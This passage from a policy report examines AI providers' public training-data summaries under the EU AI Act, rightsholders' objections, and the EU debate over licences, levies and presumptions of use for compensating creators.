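Most of the faults in the four labelled summaries were easy to fix. SpeakLeash referred readers to outside papers for its list of public datasets. Hugging Face left out a field on synthetic data and published its summary as an interactive page that was hard to save. Bria AI gave contact details for its representative but not for itself. Microsoft's summary had more serious faults. It lacked the section on user data, and it answered the question about public data by saying that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal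 information".

These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, and nobody compared the answers with the training data. Providers with little to disclose can also score well more easily. Bria AI reported only licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail, and Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative had no crawled data of their own to describe. The high grades are good evidence that a willing provider can complete the template, but they provide almost no information about the domain list, the template's most contested field.

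### What the large providers have published

Large companies were slow to publish their summaries. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were releasing new models without meeting even the template's reduced standard. Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025, but the first version of its summary is dated 2 July 2026. Most of the others published theirs around 2 August, when enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries on 7 August, with an average grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

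The running count of published summaries in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later reached 80. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and NVIDIA had each published at least one, as had the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Small European developers such as the French company Pleias had the best grades. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or Mistral had scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness.

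The lab also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary and lacked one, including Google's video generator Veo 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The list is preliminary and may contain errors, because one summary can cover several models if its content is the same for all of them. For example, the lab could not tell whether OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 Luna was meant to cover GPT-5.6 Sol. There is also no official register of summaries, so the lab may have missed some.

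OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 were both on time. OpenAI dated its summary the day before its model's EU release, and Anthropic dated its summary the day of release. Each company names one crawler of its own, GPTBot for OpenAI and ClaudeBot for Anthropic, so publishers can search their server logs for that crawler's visits.

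Anthropic gives its collection period as March 2024 to July 2026, so a newspaper that has blocked ClaudeBot since before March 2024 knows that its block was in place for the whole crawl. OpenAI gives its period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023, so the start date cannot refer to that crawler. OpenAI does not explain the date, which may reflect the age of some pages or an older crawl by someone else.

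OpenAI is more forthcoming about opt-outs. It says that GPTBot is designed to respect robots.txt, and that it takes steps to apply blocks on GPTBot to pages in public web datasets where those signals are available. This goes further than the Code of Practice, if OpenAI does it thoroughly. Anthropic's crawler follows robots.txt "where appropriate", a phrase the company does not define.

Neither company lists any of the domains it crawled. OpenAI describes the most relevant ones as academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals. Anthropic mentions technical documentation, open-source software, reference works, document sharing and mathematics, and adds that the sites include "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". The regional newspaper from the invented example could not tell from either document whether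 the company had used its articles.

The summaries are not much better on public datasets. Both companies name Common Crawl but don't say which of its periodic releases they used, which would have let a publisher look up its own pages. Anthropic also discloses that part of its data comes from "acquired physical texts", from which a novelist can learn that the company used printed books, but not whose books they were.

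Other providers have treated the domain field in much the same way. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) refers to websites in the educational, government, legal and research sectors. NVIDIA names public datasets in an appendix to its summary for one Nemotron model and reports that it ran a crawler, but leaves the domain field blank. As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that named the websites it crawled.

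Providers have a reason to withhold domain names, because every publisher on a list of 100,000 domains would learn whom to sue. They also have a legal argument, though a weak one. Recital 107 allows a summary in narrative form, and the Commission describes the domain list as having a "summarised narrative form". But the instructions for the field call for a list of domain names, with example.com as the model, and the Commission treats use of the template as mandatory. A description of the kinds of site a company visited belongs in the field just above.

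A provider can legitimately omit the domain list if it neither crawls the web nor has anyone crawl for it. The Italian company Domyn (2026) lists no domains for its model Domyn Large for this reason. It instead names and links to four large public datasets, including FineWeb-2, a collection of web text in many languages. A publisher with the technical skill to search FineWeb-2 can find out which of its pages are included, which a list of domains would not show.

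## Rightsholders' complaints and the debate on paying creators

Creators' organisations objected to the template before any provider had filled it in. IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) had 40 signatories and appeared on 30 July 2025, six days after the template. IFPI represents record companies, and the other signatories represent songwriters, novelists, translators, photographers, actors, journalists, film producers and newspaper publishers, among others.

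The rightsholders rejected the template, the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines for providers as a "missed opportunity", and said the Commission had largely ignored their feedback. They argued that the template would not provide enough transparency about most of the works used in training. They asked the Commission to revisit the documents and to enforce Article 53 "in a meaningful way".

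The statement does not identify any clause to rewrite or propose a way to pay creators, probably because the coalition was so broad. Publishers regularly bargain with journalists over shares of income, as record companies do with musicians. These groups could agree that AI companies should disclose more without agreeing on who should get the money.

The European Commission kept its approach. In its 2026 *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, it defends the template as a "clear and uniform framework" and promises to review it where necessary. Most large developers signed the Code, but Meta refused, complaining that the Code went further than the AI Act, which is the opposite of the creators' objection.

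### What a rightsholder can do today

A rightsholder who suspects that a company trained a model on her work can start by complaining to the provider. This costs almost nothing, but only signatories of the Code have promised to deal with complaints, and they set no deadline for doing so.

A photographer can also write to the AI Office, which, according to the European Commission, checks providers' training summaries against the template. A missing list of domains should be the easiest breach to establish, since the Office only has to read the published summary. But under the AI Act, only downstream providers, the companies that build a model into their own products, have a formal right to complain to the Office. The Office may act on her letter, but she cannot force it to.

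Only a court can award a photographer damages, and she has to prove that the AI company used her work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, notes that claimants mostly manage this only when the work is recognisable in the model's output. GEMA could do this with famous song lyrics, but a photographer whose 300 pictures were among billions usually cannot. The EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights lets courts order a party to disclose information, but a claimant can request this only as part of an infringement case.

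Proof of training may not be enough either. Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, has pointed to GEMA's separate case against the music generator Suno. According to Cornelißen, she said the Munich court applied American law to training that took place in the United States.

### Parliament's resolution and the Commission's reply

The European Parliament proposed to change most of this in *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution it adopted on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was the rapporteur. The resolution is not binding. Only the Commission can propose the legislation Parliament wants, and it may decline to do so.

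Parliament wants providers to publish an itemised list of every copyright-protected work they used for training. If a provider is not fully transparent, Parliament wants courts to presume that it used the claimant's work unless it proves otherwise. A provider that loses would also have to pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs.

These two demands are hard to combine. Copyright arises without registration, so it covers most web pages and holiday photographs as well as novels. A complete list for a large language model could run to billions of entries, many with no identifiable owner. If the presumption applied whenever the list was incomplete, it would apply to almost every provider. The operative part of the resolution is milder than its recitals. It calls for "transparency and source documentation", which providers could give to an intermediary such as the EU Intellectual Property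 Office, and it takes trade secrets into account for some records.

Parliament favours paying creators through voluntary collective licences, negotiated sector by sector, and insists that developers respect any refusal to license. It asks the Commission to look for a way to pay for past use, but opposes a global licence that would let providers train on everything for a flat fee. It wants the Intellectual Property Office to run a list of opt-outs. It would also apply EU copyright law to any generative model on the EU market, wherever the provider trained it, and bar models that do not comply.

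Parliament goes further for the press and wants AI companies to obtain express consent before using articles for purposes beyond training, such as fetching them to answer a question. It also asks the Commission to consider making providers compensate news outlets from which they demonstrably divert readers and revenue.

The European Commission welcomed the resolution but committed itself to little:

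- **Itemised list.** It pointed to the existing template and said it would explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders obtain information.
- **Presumption of use.** It did not take a position, but said it would investigate ways to strengthen rightsholders' hand in enforcement.
- **Licensing.** It would explore whether new measures could make licences easier to conclude, taking account of the market value of works.
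- **Past use.** It listed Parliament's paragraph on the subject in a heading, then said nothing specific about it.
- **Opt-outs.** It was finishing its study of a fingerprint registry and working with stakeholders on machine-readable formats.
- **Training abroad.** It did not respond to Parliament's demand.
- **The press.** It would examine how well the press publishers' right works and whether current law can limit the harm when AI answers replace visits to news sites.

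### Licences, levies and presumptions

The debate about paying creators mixes up four ideas. An individual licence is a contract between one developer and one rightsholder. In collective licensing, an organisation such as GEMA grants permission for many rightsholders at once. The law imposes a statutory payment, often called a levy, whether or not anyone has negotiated. A presumption of use is a rule of evidence and does not by itself create a right to payment.

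| Idea | Who pays | Who receives | Can creators refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licensing | The developer that wants the work | The rightsholder who signs | Yes |
| Voluntary collective licensing | The developer that takes the licence | The rightsholders represented, after the organisation's costs | Yes, by not taking part |
| Statutory payment or levy | Every company the law covers | Usually rightsholders, through collecting societies; sometimes libraries or a public fund | Depends on the scheme |
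| Presumption of use | The provider, if it loses in court | The claimant who wins | It leaves this right unchanged |

Individual licensing needs no new law. A newspaper that reserves its rights can sell licences to AI developers, and some large publishers have done so. But licensing works individually would be expensive for large datasets. If clearing each picture separately cost one euro, a dataset the size of LAION's would cost €5.85 billion to clear, before paying any photographers. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that even a well-functioning market cannot reach most training content, because the deals happen between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders.

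Bargaining power is a problem even for publishers large enough to negotiate. In his *Like Company* Opinion, Szpunar wrote that his reading of the law leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers", because chatbots need articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026) doubts this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, and asks what each side loses if the talks fail. Szpunar himself observed that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find in search. The chatbot can still answer from another newspaper's article.

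This is a good argument about Google and about news that many outlets report. It is weaker for developers without a search engine, who cannot take away a publisher's search traffic, and for archives or investigative reporting that only one publisher has. It also concerns AI-generated answers more than training, and publishers can refuse training separately through Google-Extended. Defenders of individual licensing can reply that competition law should deal with Google. Schrepel notes that the Commission had opened an investigation into the same conduct eleven months before the Opinion.

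Collective licensing reduces the number of negotiations. A developer could take one licence from a photographers' society, which would divide the money among its members. But the society can license only the rights its members have entrusted to it, and the owners of the most valuable catalogues may prefer to make their own deals. A developer also has little reason to pay for works whose rightsholders have not reserved their rights.

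For the press, Parliament suggests considering a presumption that a collective organisation represents publishers and journalists for AI uses, while leaving each of them free to license individually. The organisation would then represent even those who never joined. This presumption concerns who may sign a licence, so it is separate from a presumption of use, which concerns what a model was trained on.

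### Designing a levy

Some support for a levy comes from the AI industry. Open Future says its proposal of 10 November 2026 follows Mistral's call earlier that year for a European content levy. A levy is attractive to a company of Mistral's size, which cannot match the licensing budgets of its American competitors and would gain legal certainty. Open Future consulted Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs but says the proposal is its own.

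Under Open Future's scheme, any company that sells access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of its revenue from those sales into a single fund, wherever it trained the models. In return, it could train on publicly available content even if the rightsholder had opted out. Research would be exempt. Releasing a model under an open-source licence would also be exempt until somebody sold access to the model. Most of the fund would go to creators and other rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects.

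Open Future has not decided how large the shares should be. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a company with €2 billion in relevant EU revenue would pay €20 million. If 80% of that went to two million rightsholders, they would receive an average of €8 each. The total would grow with the number of companies paying and their sales, but a levy at this rate would not replace a freelance photographer's lost commissions.

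The most serious objection is that creators would lose the right to refuse. A novelist who does not want AI trained on her prose would get a small payment instead. Open Future replies that she could still put her work behind a paywall or another access control, which would keep it outside the scheme and available for licensing. That works well for a newspaper with subscribers but poorly for a photographer who finds clients through an open portfolio, and it does not protect copies that fans have posted elsewhere. Parliament's opposition to a flat-rate global licence suggests that many members would object to creators losing the right to refuse.

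Germany's government has suggested a levy that would let rightsholders keep the right to refuse the use of their works for training. The government has not published its paper, but Cornelißen summarises a news agency's account of it. AI providers would pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human work, even if no particular work is recognisable in the output. Collecting societies would pass the money to rightsholders who had released their works for training free of charge. Those who objected would receive nothing from the scheme but could negotiate a licence instead.

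Tying the payment to output gets around the territorial problem, because EU law governs what a system generates in the EU wherever its provider trained the model. But someone would have to decide which output competes with human work. An advertising jingle plainly does, but it is much less clear whether a list of software test cases does. Unlike Open Future's scheme, the German one also depends on opt-outs that developers can find and authorities can check. Cornelißen points out that the collecting societies, which advocated payment for output early on, would gain a large new source of income to administer.

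Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a short consultation response from the organisation behind the widely used open licences, proposes a levy to support a general fund for open information. Individual creators would have no right to payment. This would avoid the cost of calculating millions of tiny shares, though a songwriter might reasonably object to her work financing someone else's archive.

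A different objection is that compulsory payments would slow down European AI. Biga (2026) argues this in *The Battle for Data*, a paper for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Meta funded the research. Biga estimates that unrestricted mining could add €1.2 trillion to EU GDP by 2035. By his estimate, the present opt-out system would preserve €942 billion of this compared with a system in which developers needed permission for every work, and the other €258 billion would be lost because rightsholders can opt out. He warns that mandatory fees at this stage could stifle the industry and leave creators with no future revenue to share, and that companies will move to countries with looser rules.

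The large figure assumes that a permission system would substantially slow AI development, and it comes from comparing the opt-out with that system, not with a levy. A levy set at a modest percentage of revenue would not require developers to find and ask millions of owners, which is Biga's main worry. Companies also could not avoid it by moving their training to another country, because Open Future and the German government would tie the payment to business in the EU. A levy could still raise prices or keep some models off the European market, as the German government warns.

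### What a presumption of use would change

A presumption of use would help a photographer who cannot inspect a model. Under Parliament's version, she would only have to show that the provider had not met its transparency duties. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would instead apply the presumption when some indication, such as a model's output, makes it plausible that the work was used. The claimant would then need some evidence about her own work, and a provider would not face the presumption merely because its paperwork was incomplete.

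According to Biga, a presumption would be one of the major barriers to data access that the present system avoids. Proving that a dataset of trillions of words does not contain a particular text can be difficult, especially for a start-up that bought its data from someone else. The counterargument is that the provider chose the data and can keep records of it, while the photographer has access to neither the data nor the records. A provider that kept a searchable copy or index could often answer her claim quickly.

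Even if the provider failed to rebut the presumption, the rightsholder would not necessarily win. Article 4 might still permit the copying, or a court might apply American law to it. The presumption would therefore be of little use for models trained abroad without Parliament's territorial rule or something like it.

### Limits on compulsory payment

EU law may also restrict how a legislature can design a levy. In *Streamz* (C-663/24), Google, Spotify, Meta, the large record companies and others are challenging a 2022 Belgian law. The law gives authors and performers a right to payment from streaming services and content-sharing platforms, even after assigning their exclusive rights to a producer. They cannot waive this right, and they exercise it through collecting societies.

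Szpunar was also the Advocate General in this case and delivered his Opinion on 19 November 2026. In his view, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), EU law does not in principle prevent such a right, but rightsholders must be able to authorise use of their work free of charge. The law must also prevent double payment for the same use, and the total must remain appropriate and proportionate. He considers that the Belgian scheme would breach the freedom to provide services if it prevented licences that cover several countries.

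Szpunar was not discussing AI, and the Court has yet to rule. If the judges follow him, a national AI levy would have to let a blogger offer her writing to anyone for free. It would also have to take account of licence fees that a newspaper already receives from a developer paying the levy. Germany's plan to pay only those who release their works, and leave the others to negotiate, looks designed to keep the levy separate from licence fees. Open Future's single EU fund would avoid splitting the market between countries, but its claim to payment cannot be waived, and companies might pay both the levy and a licence for overlapping content.

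The EU legislature has more freedom than Belgium because it can amend the directives that Szpunar was interpreting, but it cannot amend the Charter of Fundamental Rights or the international copyright treaties in the same way. The Commission has said that a registry of opt-outs must not circumvent the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which forbids formalities as a condition of protection. A scheme that abolished opt-outs would raise the question of whether it passed the three-step test.

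### The review of the Copyright Directive

The Commission is reviewing the Copyright Directive. On 13 May 2026 it opened a call for evidence for a possible "Directive enhancing the copyright environment for European creativity and innovation", according to *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*, a notice from OPI, the Greek copyright office. A more detailed consultation opened on 29 September and closed on 3 November. It covered AI as well as live-event piracy, payments to musicians and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

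National governments have pressed for a quick proposal. On 17 November, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that 11 countries backed a German initiative. Three days later, Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, counted 15, including France, Poland and Spain. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), a French trade report of 3 December, put the number at 13. Whichever count is right, the group wants AI companies to pay, but the other countries do not necessarily share Germany's preference for a levy on output.

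According to Cornelißen, the Commission's work programme includes a legislative package touching on copyright, scheduled for the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, and a directive would need national laws to implement it. The 2019 Copyright Directive took almost five years, from the Commission's proposal in September 2016 to the deadline for national laws in June 2021. At the same pace, creators could not count on a new right to payment until early 2032.
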